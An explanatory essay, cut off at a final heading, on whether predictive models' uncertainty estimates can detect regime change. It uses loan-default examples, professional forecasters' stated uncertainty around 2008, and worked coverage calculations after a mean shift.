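# Can AI uncertainty estimates detect regime change in deployment environments?

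## What would it mean for a model's uncertainty to detect a regime change?

A predictive model turns inputs, such as the facts on a loan application, into a prediction, such as whether the borrower will repay. Many models also give an uncertainty estimate, which is a probability, a range or some other score that indicates how likely the prediction is to be right, or how far off it may be. Engineers fit a model to past cases and then deploy it on new ones, so both the prediction and the uncertainty estimate assume that new cases arise in the same way as the old ones. Sometimes this permanently stops being true, for example when lenders change whom they lend to or a recession changes who can repay. Econometricians call this a structural break, and the more general name is regime change. A user would want the model's uncertainty to rise at that point, because its predictions will probably get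 worse and the outcomes that would show this may be a year or two away.

Evidence from human forecasters gives some reason to doubt that a model's uncertainty will detect a regime change. *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty* (Clements, 2012) compared the uncertainty that US professional forecasters stated in advance (ex ante) with the size of their later errors (ex post). The recession that began around 2008 greatly increased their longer-range errors on output growth but hardly changed the uncertainty they stated.

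### Intervals, coverage and calibration

The data-generating process is the real mechanism that produces the inputs and outcomes a model encounters. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) writes it as a probability distribution p\*(x, y) over inputs x and outcomes y, which we observe only through samples.

Suppose a bank's model gives each of 1,000 new borrowers a 3% probability of default. If that figure is right and the borrowers default independently of one another, about 30 will default. The count has roughly a 90% chance of landing between 21 and 39, so that range is a 90% prediction interval. If the bank makes the same forecast for 50 batches of loans, coverage is the share of batches whose count falls inside the interval. Coverage is 90%, as stated, if 45 batches do, but if only 35 do, it is 70% and the intervals are too narrow. More generally,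 a model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

Calibration is an average. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) points out that overconfidence in some regions can cancel underconfidence in others. For example, a loan model that underestimates default risk for borrowers with poor credit scores and overestimates it for those with good scores may look well calibrated across all its loans.

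### Noise and ignorance

The interval from 21 to 39 reflects only chance. Even a bank that knew the default rate was exactly 3% could not narrow it, and statisticians call this part of uncertainty aleatoric. But the bank has to estimate the rate from earlier loans. If 15 of 500 earlier loans defaulted, the true rate could easily be 2% or 4%, and a 90% interval that accounts for this runs from about 15 to 45 defaults in the next 1,000 loans. The extra width is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited knowledge. With 50,000 earlier loans, it nearly disappears and the interval shrinks back to 21 to 39. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a person who knows no Swahili and may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as about the result of a coin toss. The person can look up the word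 in a dictionary but has no way to learn the result of the toss beforehand.

Epistemic uncertainty should rise after a regime change, because the old cases are now less informative about the new ones. Aleatoric uncertainty may rise or fall. Default counts are noisier at a default rate of 6% than at 3%, and less noisy at 1%, but a model can estimate this noise correctly only after it has learned the new rate.

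In the arithmetic above, the epistemic part shrank because the number of past loans grew, but the calculation doesn't account for whether those loans are still relevant. If the true rate doubles to 6%, the bank with 50,000 old loans still issues an interval of 21 to 39 while the expected count is 60, and coverage drops from 90% to under 1%. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with a coin. An observer can estimate the coin's bias from a run of tosses and put a confidence interval around it, but if someone may swap the coin between tosses, assessing the uncertainty becomes "difficult, if not impossible".

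More data of the old kind does not help either. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small construction. All the training cases have the same input value, and their outcomes are coin flips that carry no information about anything else. At another input value, which never appears in training, a single hidden bit fixes the outcome. No amount of training data reduces the uncertainty there, but one observation at that value removes it entirely. A bank that has lent only to salaried staff is in much the same position when it considers self-employed applicants. Young also shows that the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the disagreement between the predictions of several separately trained networks, can fall to zero under some kinds of training while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. A deployed system's estimate may therefore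 not rise even when the true uncertainty is large.

Researchers do not agree that two categories are enough. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds the literature incoherent, with researchers using the same two words for different quantities. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) separates out "distributional uncertainty", which arises from a mismatch between training and test data. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, argue for a third category, domain uncertainty, which concerns whether an input belongs to the population the model learned from. The two-way split is adequate for most of what follows, but a regime change raises the question that domain uncertainty is meant to address separately.

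### What can change in a loan-default model

A joint distribution splits into two factors, p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x). For the bank, p(x) describes who applies and gets a loan, and p(y | x) is the chance that a borrower with given recorded facts defaults. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not, as when the bank gets more young borrowers but young borrowers are as risky as before. In a concept shift, p(y | x) changes "with or without a change in P(X)" (*Frouros*, 2022), so the same age, income and credit score now go with a different risk. Econometricians also use the term "location shift" for a regime change in which the average level of a variable moves, as when the default rate jumps from 3% to 6%.

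Mortgage data can show both kinds of shift at once. In *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) fitted separate models to loans from the second quarters of 2006 and 2010, using data from Fannie Mae, the US mortgage-finance company. The default rate fell from 2.88% to 0.58% between those dates. Lesnik and Schäfer attribute most of the fall to stricter lending, which had removed risky applicants, and that is covariate shift. Among borrowers with credit scores below 706, however, the 2006 model predicted that 2.4% of the 2010 loans would default, and 2.77% did. Borrowers with the same recorded characteristics had become slightly riskier, which is the other kind of shift. The raw default rate in this group had fallen from 6.36% to 2.77%, so a bank that watched only that rate would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

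An earlier and bigger failure involved subprime mortgages that lenders had sold on to investors, which Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*. Investors could check a credit score but not a loan officer's impression of the applicant, so as lenders sold more loans, they had less reason to gather such impressions. Among borrowers who looked identical on paper, those who received loans became riskier. A model fitted to loans from 1997–2000 predicted that about 6% of 2004 loans would default, but 13.9% did. When Rajan and colleagues ran the same exercise within the early period, on low-documentation loans, the average error was close to zero, so the later error wasn't simply due to a poor model. Falling house prices explain only part of it, since about half the error remained after they accounted for prices and refitted the model on more recent loans.

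In the published version, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) describe the change as one in "the mapping from observables to loan defaults", which makes it a concept shift. But the cause was a change in the mix of borrowers, in a characteristic that the model's inputs did not record. If the inputs had included the loan officers' impressions, the same event would have been at least partly a covariate shift. Both the right label and the chance of detecting the change from the inputs alone therefore depend on which variables the model receives.

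Covariate shift is the milder of the two. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) calls it "rather benign in principle", because the correct probability for each borrower stays the same and a correct model does not need to change. In practice, a model trained on only a few young borrowers may estimate their risk poorly, and will then make more errors as their share grows.

A single strange result is not a regime change. If a factory closes and 50 loans in one batch go bad, but the next batches return to about 30, the process has not changed; the batch was an outlier. Regular variation is not a regime change either. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) gives the example of summers being hotter than winters, which is part of the process. When an odd batch first arrives, an outlier and the start of a new regime can look exactly alike, and we can only tell them apart from later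 batches. An uncertainty estimate that jumps at each oddity and then settles has therefore flagged unusual cases, which is useful, but has not yet identified a lasting change.

### Before the change, on arrival, or after the errors

A claim that uncertainty "detected" a change needs a date attached. Suppose that from January lenders stop checking applicants' incomes.

The model's uncertainty might rise in December, before any changed loan exists. For that, the model needs information that precedes the change, such as news of the lenders' plans or a history of earlier changes and the signs that came before them. If the history shows only that lending rules have changed about once every ten years, without the signs, the model can keep its intervals permanently wider to allow for another change, but they will be no wider in December than in June. Some definitions rule out anticipation. *Learning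 from Data Streams*, for example, defines concept drift, its name for such changes, as an unforeseeable change to the data-generating process.

Uncertainty might instead rise in January, when the first changed applications come in and nobody has yet had time to default. Detecting the change this early doesn't require outcomes, but the applications must differ in some respect that the model records, and the uncertainty estimate must respond to that difference. If the forms look the same as before, a model with fixed parameters that scores each form separately will give the same uncertainty estimates, because it performs the same calculation on the same inputs.

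The remaining possibility is that uncertainty rises only after loans have gone bad. A frozen model's confidence does not react to its mistakes, so the errors have to be fed back by refitting the model or through a separate monitor. Outcomes can take a long time to arrive, and Rajan and colleagues counted defaults over the two years after a loan began. Detection can also require many loans. For the low-score Fannie Mae borrowers, the 2006 model would predict 168 defaults in 7,000 loans, and about 194 would occur, a gap only twice the size of ordinary chance variation. The number of observations between a change and the alarm is called the detection delay.

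These claims differ greatly in value to the bank. A warning in December could prevent the bad loans, and a warning in January could limit them to a few weeks' lending. By the time borrowers default, the bank already holds two years of the new loans.

### A badly calibrated number can still be a good alarm

Suppose a classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 50% after a regime change, while its average confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answers, falls from 92% to 75%. The classifier is now badly calibrated, because its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 25 points, up from 2 before the change. But its average confidence has also dropped by 17 points, and if that average normally varies by only a point or two from day to day, an operator monitoring it would notice the drop at once.

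A model's uncertainty estimates can detect a regime change as long as they behave differently in the two regimes, even if they are poorly calibrated. For example, squaring every confidence score would ruin the calibration of a well-calibrated model, but squaring any alarm threshold on individual scores as well would give exactly the same detections and false alarms as before.

A model can also be calibrated without its uncertainty responding to a regime change. Ovadia and colleagues note that a model which returns the overall frequency for every input is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. A loan model that gives every applicant a 3% chance of default is calibrated as long as 3% of them default, but its output stays the same whoever applies. If a model were calibrated both before and after a change that reduced its accuracy, its confidence would have to fall too, which Ovadia and colleagues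 describe as ideal. But the bank can check calibration only on outcomes it already has, and those come from the old regime.

*Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested several object detectors, which find and label things in pictures, on ordinary photographs and then on unusual depictions such as tattoos. On the tattoos, Faster R-CNN's detection accuracy score fell by about 76%, and the entropy of its predictions (a measure of how widely a model spreads its probabilities) nearly doubled, from 0.796 to 1.569. RT-DETRx's score fell by about 69%, but its entropy rose only slightly. The paper interprets the small rise as overconfidence and recommends stronger calibration. Calibration would make the entropy values easier to interpret, but rescaling them would not remove any overlap between the values for ordinary photographs and those for tattoos.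 Whether the small rise could serve as an alarm depends on how much entropy varies among ordinary photographs.

That variation sets the false-alarm rate, and a reported rise in uncertainty is hard to interpret without knowing that rate. Suppose a monitor checks a model once a day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on any day when nothing has changed, and real regime changes happen once every five years. The operator will get about 90 false alarms for each real change and will probably switch the monitor off within months. A rate of one false alarm per 1,000 days reduces that to about two, but the stricter threshold will usually take longer to catch a real change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) handles this trade-off in the standard way, with a statistical test that caps the probability of a false alarm and then seeks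 the shortest average time to a true alarm.

Judging inputs one at a time is even harder. Aldomà and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and tested them on a mix in which one picture in five was a photograph of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total uncertainty, but many ordinary test pictures did too. A threshold strict enough to reject the house numbers would also have rejected those pictures.

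A rise in uncertainty can also signal a real change that does no harm. If the bank's new applicants are younger but the model handles young borrowers well, the rise reflects a real covariate shift, but stopping the model would be a mistake. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) therefore requires a quantity that changes if and only if the model has deteriorated, which is much stricter than requiring it to change whenever the data do. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) introduced a detector with this aim for models of tabular data, the kind a bank holds. The detector gave fewer false alarms on harmless shifts than methods that ignore the labels, but it still fired when a harmless shift was large enough.

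## Did professional forecasters' uncertainty stay flat in 2008?

Clements reported flat uncertainty in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968 and which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run since 1990. Unlike a deployed model, which receives only a fixed set of inputs, the survey's roughly 40 respondents could read in 2008 that banks were failing, so they had a chance to become less sure before their own forecasts went wrong.

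### From bins to a standard deviation

Each quarter the Philadelphia Fed asks forecasters for a single best guess of output growth, called a point forecast, and for the probability that growth will fall in each of several ranges, or bins, such as 1% to 2%. The probabilities must add up to 100%, and the lowest and highest bins are open-ended. Forecasters fill in one set of bins for the current calendar year and another for the next, so in early 2008 they were forecasting about four quarters ahead for 2008 and eight for 2009. Both horizons shrink as the year goes on.

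Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to growth between 0% and 1%, 20% to the next bin, 40% to the range from 2% to 3%, and then 20% and 10% to the two bins above. The simplest method places each bin's probability at its midpoint. The mean is then 2.5%, and the variance is the weighted average of the squared distances from it:

σ² = 0.1 × (0.5 − 2.5)² + 0.2 × (1.5 − 2.5)² + 0.4 × 0² + 0.2 × (3.5 − 2.5)² + 0.1 × (4.5 − 2.5)² = 1.2

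The forecaster's ex ante uncertainty is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, which is about 1.1 percentage points. Some researchers spread the probability evenly across each bin, which raises the figure slightly. Others fit a smooth curve, usually a normal distribution, which tends to lower it. For US growth forecasts eight quarters ahead, Clements got an average of 1.10 with midpoints and 1.01 with fitted curves. The choice of method matters little when the open-ended bins are nearly empty, but they were not nearly empty in the recession.

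### Average uncertainty and disagreement

There are two obvious ways to summarise a whole panel. One is to average the forecasters' individual variances. The other is to average their probabilities bin by bin and measure the width of the combined forecast. The results differ, by an amount that Boero, Smith and Wallis (2014), in *The Measurement and Characteristics of Professional Forecasters’ Uncertainty*, set out as an identity:

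σ²_A = (1/n) Σ σ²_i + (1/n) Σ (μ_i − μ_A)²

Here μ_i and σ²_i are the mean and variance of forecaster i's distribution, and μ_A and σ²_A are those of the averaged distribution. The first sum is the average individual uncertainty, and the second measures disagreement, the spread of the forecasters' means. The identity holds for distributions of any shape.

If two forecasters each state a standard deviation of 1 and expect growth of 1% and 3%, the averaged forecast has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. If their predictions move apart to 0% and 4%, its variance becomes 1 + 4 = 5 and its standard deviation rises from 1.4 to 2.2, although neither forecaster has become less sure. A chart of the averaged forecast can therefore show uncertainty rising even when no forecaster reported an increase. Clements avoided this by averaging the individual standard deviations.

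### The United States through the recession

Clements's comparison covers 1983 to 2010, first with all the surveys and then without those from 2007 onwards. The table gives the results for output growth, in percentage points. "Realized" is the standard deviation of the errors in the average point forecast, so it measures ex post uncertainty.

| Quarters ahead | Realized, all surveys | Realized, surveys to 2006 | Stated, all surveys | Stated, surveys to 2006 |
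|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.60 | 1.21 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Including the recession surveys raises the realized figure by about a third at eight quarters ahead and slightly lowers the stated figure. At four quarters or less, it barely changes either figure. Over the whole period, the forecasters were overconfident at long range. The 90% intervals that Clements derived from their bins contained actual growth only 60% of the time at eight quarters ahead, compared with 88% at three.

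One quarter ahead, the forecasters made the opposite mistake and stated far more uncertainty than their errors justified. By the fourth quarter of a year, most of that year's growth has already happened, and much of it is in the official statistics. If quarterly growth rates were independent, uncertainty about the year should by then have fallen to 15% of its level eight quarters ahead. Realized uncertainty fell to 18% of that level, but stated uncertainty fell only to 46%. The forecasters thus adjusted their stated uncertainty only weakly, even to information that arrives on schedule every year.

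A 28-year average, however, is a poor test of what happened in a single year. If every forecaster's stated uncertainty had jumped by half for one year, the average would have risen by less than 2%. The realized figure is much more sensitive to a bad year because it squares the errors before averaging them. Clements's numbers imply that errors in forecasting growth for 2008 to 2010 account for nearly half of the total squared error at eight quarters. Forecasters also stated more uncertainty in the 1980s than later, so their uncertainty could have risen in 2008 from its recent level and still have been below the long-run average.

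Rossi, Sekhposyan and Soupre (2020), in *Understanding the Sources of Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, found that forecasters' ex ante uncertainty was roughly constant up to 2007 and rose only towards the end of the recession, which lasted from December 2007 to June 2009. Their series is quarterly, from 1981 to 2014, so it can show a short rise. They scored each averaged forecast by taking the expected distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, then subtracting half the expected distance between two such draws. They use the subtracted term as their measure of ex ante uncertainty because it does not depend on the outcome. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, it equals σ/√π.

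Part of this late rise may come from the method. The σ in the formula is that of the averaged forecast, so by the identity above it includes disagreement, which in the same data peaked in 2009, after the recession had ended. Rossi and colleagues also blended the forecasts for the current and next years to keep the horizon at four quarters. In the third quarter, each year gets half the weight. If forecasters then expect growth of −2% this year and 2% next year, each with a standard deviation of 1, the blend has a standard deviation of 2.2. Gaps of this kind are likely when a recession is about to end. Blending alone does not explain the result, because the pattern is nearly the same in the first-quarter surveys, which need no blending, but the measure still includes disagreement in those surveys.

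Averaging forecasters' individual standard deviations leaves out the disagreement between their central forecasts. Marco Del Negro, an economist at the New York Fed, plotted that average in *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. For forecasts of the next year's output growth, the average fell from the 1980s to the early 1990s, stayed fairly constant until the Great Recession, then rose slightly and levelled off. The rise was small compared with the differences between forecasters. For most of the period, the most certain forecasters stated standard deviations below 1, while the least certain often stated more than 2.

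*Macroeconomic Uncertainty Through the Lens of Professional Forecasters* instead estimates uncertainty from the errors of consensus survey forecasts, and finds one of its three major spikes in the 2007–09 recession. This is consistent with forecasters' stated uncertainty staying nearly flat, because their errors grew much more than it did.

### Britain and the euro area

British forecasters responded more visibly. Boero and colleagues studied 27 quarterly surveys from May 2006 to November 2012, in which the Bank of England asked City firms, consultancies and academic institutions about growth and inflation one, two and three years ahead. Just over twenty usually answered each question. Uncertainty and disagreement changed little for the first two years, then rose rapidly at all three horizons. The median forecaster's standard deviation reached a local peak in the February 2009 survey, which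 forecasters filled in in late January, about four months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The Bank of England had cut its interest rate by three percentage points since the previous survey.

Disagreement rose proportionately more than individual uncertainty in every case. Where disagreement rose most, it also contributed more to widening the averaged forecast. The Bank publishes that forecast, so readers would have seen a bigger increase in uncertainty than the individual forecasters reported. Rounding may also have hidden some of the increase in individual uncertainty. Nearly two-thirds of the non-zero probabilities in the survey were multiples of five, and a forecaster who rounds this heavily may not record a small loss of confidence.

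The European Central Bank has run a similar survey since 1999, with about 60 forecasters in a typical round. Changes in the panel's membership are a serious problem here. Between the second and third quarters of 2005, the number who gave probabilities for growth two years ahead fell from 49 to 35. If the missing forecasters were unusually certain, the panel's average uncertainty would rise even if nobody had changed their mind. *Measures of Macroeconomic Uncertainty for the ECB's Survey of Professional Forecasters* (López-Pérez, 2014) therefore compared only people who had answered two consecutive rounds. Their uncertainty declined from the second half of 2004 to 2007, rose sharply from 2008 to mid-2009 and then mostly fell.

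Euro area forecasters' uncertainty did not stay flat in 2008, but they had been growing more confident for about three years before the crisis, so they did not see it coming.

The size of the increase depends on how forecasters are weighted. In *Weighted Averages of Individual Measures of Uncertainty*, López-Pérez (2015) gave more weight to forecasters with better records and found a much larger rise since the start of the crisis than simple averages show. Good forecasters may have reacted more strongly, but the weighted average could also have risen because weight shifted towards people who were always less sure. Earlier research on the same survey had found that the best performers tended to state wider distributions.

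Outside a crisis, changes in these forecasters' confidence are a poor guide to their accuracy. Rich, Song and Tracy (2012), in *The Measurement and Behavior of Uncertainty*, found no correspondence between changes in uncertainty and predictive accuracy in the euro-area survey. This may be partly because confidence is largely a personal trait. Rich and Tracy (2017), in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, found that stated uncertainty differed strongly and persistently between forecasters, whereas disagreement depended much more on the date.

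### Disagreement as a substitute for stated uncertainty

Most surveys collect only point forecasts, so economists often use disagreement among forecasters as a proxy for uncertainty, much as engineers do with ensembles of neural networks. Boero and colleagues found it a poor proxy in British data from the calm years 1996 to 2005. When they added data from the crisis, disagreement and uncertainty moved closely together. They concluded that disagreement is a useful proxy when it fluctuates widely, but its small movements in quiet periods mean little.

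Rich and Tracy reject even this qualified endorsement. In the euro-area survey, they found that a forecaster's uncertainty moved little with the distance between that person's forecast and everyone else's. They also argue that a proxy has to work on average over all conditions, since nobody would choose one because of a correlation that holds only in some periods. The US evidence makes those periods even harder to identify. Rich and Tracy report that an earlier study of the US survey found that uncertainty and disagreement moved together only when volatility was low, the opposite of the British pattern.

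An alarm only has to catch large swings, so the British result is more encouraging than Rich and Tracy allow. But an alarm based on disagreement among US forecasters would have given its strongest signal after the recession was over. Changing the alarm's threshold also wouldn't help when forecasters share the same outdated picture of the economy, because they will agree with each other.

### How the bins affect the measured width

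Through August 2008, the Bank of England's survey form had four bins for growth: below 1%, 1% to 2%, 2% to 3%, and above 3%. In that month's survey, forecasters on average put 38% of their probability for the year ahead in the lowest bin. The Bank split that bin in November 2008 and again in February 2009, when measured uncertainty peaked.

A change like this can alter measured uncertainty even if forecasters' beliefs stay the same. Suppose a forecaster using the new form gives a 30% chance of growth below −1%, 30% of growth between −1% and 0%, 25% between 0% and 1%, 10% between 1% and 2%, and 5% between 2% and 3%. If we treat the open bin as one point wide, like its neighbours, the midpoint method gives a standard deviation of 1.14. On the old form, the same person would have put 85% in the single bin below 1%. The midpoint method would have treated that bin as running from 0% to 1%, giving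 a standard deviation of 0.51, less than half as large.

Boero and colleagues fitted normal distributions, so they did not have to invent a boundary for the open bin. In this example, a fitted curve gives about 1.5 on the old form and 1.3 on the new one, so the switch would have slightly lowered measured uncertainty. The new bins alone are therefore unlikely to explain the British peak, though its exact height is uncertain.

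The euro-area form had the same weakness. *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) reports that forecasters' probabilities for growth were concentrated in the lowest bin in the first quarter of 2009. One forecaster put 100% on growth below −1% and gave a point forecast of −2.9%. Under the usual conventions, this person would count as almost certain that growth would be between −2% and −1%. López-Pérez left out forecasts that put this much probability in an open bin. That prevents false certainty, but it also removes some of the most pessimistic forecasts when they are most interesting.

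*A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys* (Del Negro, Casarin and Bassetti, 2023) shows that the output-growth bins in the United States changed in 1992, 2009 and 2020. The last two dates are close to the two most recent rises in measured uncertainty. When the pandemic began in 2020, average uncertainty about the next year's growth doubled, according to Liberty Street Economics. That figure comes from a series of second-quarter surveys, and in the second quarter of 2020 the survey's managers moved the form's outer limits and greatly widened the bins in the tails. The pandemic surely made forecasters less certain, but the new form may have added to the measured jump.

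This could also make a prompt rise in uncertainty look late. Early in a slump, the old form puts pessimistic forecasts into one open-ended bin, which hides some of their width. When the survey's managers add bins, that width becomes visible, and the data show a sudden increase that may have begun several months earlier. This could explain some of the delay that Rossi and colleagues found, but nobody can recover the detail that the old forms didn't collect.

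Inflation provides a partial check, because the US inflation bins stayed the same from 1992 until 2014. Average stated uncertainty about inflation rose in the years around the 2008 recession, and a change in the bins cannot explain that rise. The inflation bins did not change in 2020 either. From 2020 to 2022, most forecasters sharply raised their inflation forecasts and their errors grew dramatically, but their stated uncertainty did not rise dramatically. Inflation in those years is a better example of flat uncertainty than output growth in 2008.

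### Flat or late?

A companion post, *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (Del Negro, Liberty Street Economics, 2024), directly tests whether changes in stated uncertainty match changes in accuracy. It regresses the logarithm of the absolute error on the logarithm of the stated standard deviation, using individual US forecasts from 1982 to 2022. A coefficient of one means that a forecaster who states 50% more uncertainty makes errors 50% larger on average, while a coefficient of zero means that stated uncertainty does not predict the size of the error.

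For output growth, the coefficient was statistically indistinguishable from zero more than five quarters ahead and from one at three quarters or less. The pattern held when the regression compared each forecaster only with their own answers at other times, which is the comparison that matters for detecting a change. For inflation, the long-range coefficients were slightly better, between 0.2 and 0.5, and leaving out the pandemic made little difference. Del Negro concludes that forecasters cannot predict the coming uncertainty regime but "have a good grasp of what regime we are in at the moment".

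Clements's finding that short-range uncertainty is too high does not contradict this, because a badly calibrated estimate can still rise before larger errors.

None of the three surveys shows forecasters' uncertainty rising before the crisis. In the US, their stated uncertainty about output growth more than a year ahead stayed roughly flat up to 2007 and through most of the recession. The later increase was small, and its exact size is in doubt because the survey's bins changed. In Britain and the euro area, uncertainty rose substantially, but only once the crisis was under way. The rise in Britain extended even to forecasts three years ahead.

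Whether uncertainty rose with the first news of the change or only after forecasters had seen their own errors is less clear. By January 2009 British forecasters had watched Lehman fail and interest rates collapse, and they had also seen several quarters of growth figures to compare with their earlier predictions. Boero and colleagues note that a few respondents seem to calculate their probabilities from a standard formula, and that forecasters who do so typically set the width of their distributions from their recent errors, sometimes adjusting it by judgement. Without that adjustment, the width cannot increase until the errors do, so some forecasters probably reported more uncertainty only after their errors had grown.

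It is also uncertain whether 2008 was a lasting regime change. Euro-area uncertainty mostly fell after mid-2009, as it would if forecasters saw the crisis as temporary, whereas US uncertainty about growth settled at its slightly higher level. The surveys are better evidence on whether people's uncertainty rises when their errors are about to grow. Human judgement may still have an advantage here over a purely statistical model, since Clements and colleagues point out that uncertainty estimates from time-series models may lag behind survey measures when there is a structural break.

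## Why can stated uncertainty stay the same when the process breaks?

A statistical model's uncertainty estimate can lag behind a structural break because the model computes it from data that the old process produced. The estimate can't reflect the break until the new process has produced some data. How much this matters depends on whether forecasters can allow for that kind of surprise in advance.

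### Three kinds of unpredictability

Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, distinguish intrinsic, instance and extrinsic unpredictability. A variable ε_t is intrinsically unpredictable if the information available one period earlier, I_{t−1}, does not change its probability distribution D, so that D(ε_t | I_{t−1}) = D(ε_t). For example, nobody can say which face of a fair die will come up, but each has a probability of one in six, so a forecaster can state the uncertainty exactly.

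Instance unpredictability arises when an extreme outcome has a non-negligible probability and nobody can tell when it will come or how large it will be. Hendry and Mizon are describing a distribution with fat tails, which makes extreme outcomes more likely than a normal distribution does. They call such an outcome a "black swan", a term they take from Nassim Taleb. A forecaster who knows the distribution can still calculate the probability of a black swan and widen the interval to allow for it. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the tails from very few extreme outcomes, and Hendry and Mizon accept that the probabilities are therefore usually unknown.

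With extrinsic unpredictability, the distribution shifts at a time and in a way that nobody anticipated, so that D_{t+1} ≠ D_t. Any probability that a forecaster computes at time t comes from D_t, but the next outcome comes from D_{t+1}. The conditional expectation, which is the average outcome given everything known at time t, is provably an unbiased forecast if the outcome comes from the same distribution as the expectation. But if the mean moves from μ_t to μ_{t+1}, the forecast is still μ_t while the outcomes centre on μ_{t+1}. The ends of a prediction interval also go wrong, because they are percentiles of D_t.

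As with an odd batch of loans, a forecaster needs later outcomes to tell a black swan from a location shift, but a few are usually enough. For any distribution with a finite variance, the probability of an outcome at least s standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/s². An outcome ten standard deviations away therefore has a probability of at most 1 in 100, and two in a row have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 if the draws are independent. What Hendry and Mizon call "flocks" of black swans are therefore improbable. After a location shift, outcomes gather around the new mean, so a forecaster who still uses the old distribution sees one apparent black swan after another. *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics* (Hendry, 2017) uses this to explain why, during the financial crisis, investment managers complained of several successive events that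 were each many standard deviations from past behaviour.

That explanation assumes the draws are independent, but in financial markets they are not. Large movements tend to follow one another, so a spell of high volatility could have produced as many surprises. The direction of the surprises is better evidence than their number. Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, point out that in the standard models of volatility, a large shock makes another large shock more likely, but the next one can have either sign. After a location shift, the surprises mostly have the same sign.

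The classification also depends on which variable the forecaster looks at. If a share price halves overnight and stays near the new level, the daily price changes contain a single black swan, while the price itself has a location shift.

### A shift of three standard deviations

Suppose a quantity varies around a constant mean μ with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, and a forecaster has 100 observations of it. The calculations here ignore estimation error by setting every sample mean and variance to its expected value. The 90% prediction interval for the next observation is then μ ± 1.645σ.

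Immediately after the hundredth observation, the mean rises by 3σ. The interval keeps its position and width because it is still calculated from the same 100 observations. The next outcome centres on μ + 3σ, so it lands inside the interval only if the noise lowers it by at least 1.355σ. Coverage therefore drops from 90% to about 9%, while the stated uncertainty stays the same.

Two worlds can share the same first hundred observations, after which the mean shifts in only one of them. Any fixed rule that computes an interval from that history, from a simple average to a large neural network, gives the same interval in both worlds, so a better formula would not help. Models that assign breaks a probability widen the interval in both. Widening it only in the world that is about to change requires information from outside the series.

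Hendry and Mizon list some candidates, including leading indicators, surveys, internet search data and prediction markets, but none is sure to help in a given case. The variable that explains a shift often moves at the same time as the shift. Oil prices, for example, account for many past changes in inflation, but they are at least as hard to forecast as inflation.

The pandemic is an extreme example. In the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, Jennifer Castle and David Hendry fit a simple model to monthly UK output from 2017 to 2019 and used it to forecast 2020. Their intervals, meant to include 95% of outcomes, were based only on data from before the pandemic and "look tiny" beside the fall in output that followed.

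Once the new process starts to produce data, the forecaster can re-estimate the mean and variance. After five observations from the new regime, 5 of the 105 observations centre on μ + 3σ. The overall mean has moved up by only 0.14σ. The variance is now the ordinary noise plus the spread between the two regimes' means:

σ² × [1 + (5/105) × (100/105) × 3²] = 1.41σ²

The standard deviation is therefore 1.19σ. The interval is 19% wider but sits far too low, and its coverage is 18%. If the forecaster uses only the last ten observations, half of them come from the new regime. The mean is then μ + 1.5σ and the standard deviation is 1.80σ. The interval is 80% wider, and its coverage is 93%. The calculation continues in the table.

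| New observations so far | All data: change in width | All data: coverage | Last ten: change in width | Last ten: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 9% | none | 9% |
| 1 | +4% | 10% | +35% | 31% |
| 5 | +19% | 18% | +80% | 93% |
| 10 | +32% | 29% | none | 90% |
| 50 | +73% | 80% | none | 90% |
| 100 | +80% | 93% | none | 90% |

When it uses all the data, the forecaster needs 100 new observations to reach the coverage it reaches after five with a ten-observation window. The short window's interval is wider only while the window contains data from both regimes. After ten new observations, it returns to its original width, which is correct because the new regime is no noisier than the old one. Someone who checked the width only before the change and after ten new observations would conclude that nothing had happened.

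The 19% increase does little for coverage, but it would be a clear warning, since without a shift, five more observations would typically change a standard deviation estimated from 100 by about 1.5%. The warning comes late because this series has no inputs apart from its own past. The first changed observation is also the first error, so the interval cannot widen in response to the shift before that error occurs. By the fifth observation, the forecaster could look at the errors directly. The probability that all five observations fall outside the old interval is 63% after the shift, compared with 1 in 100,000 if nothing has changed. Formal alarms use this difference in probability.

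### How much of the past to use

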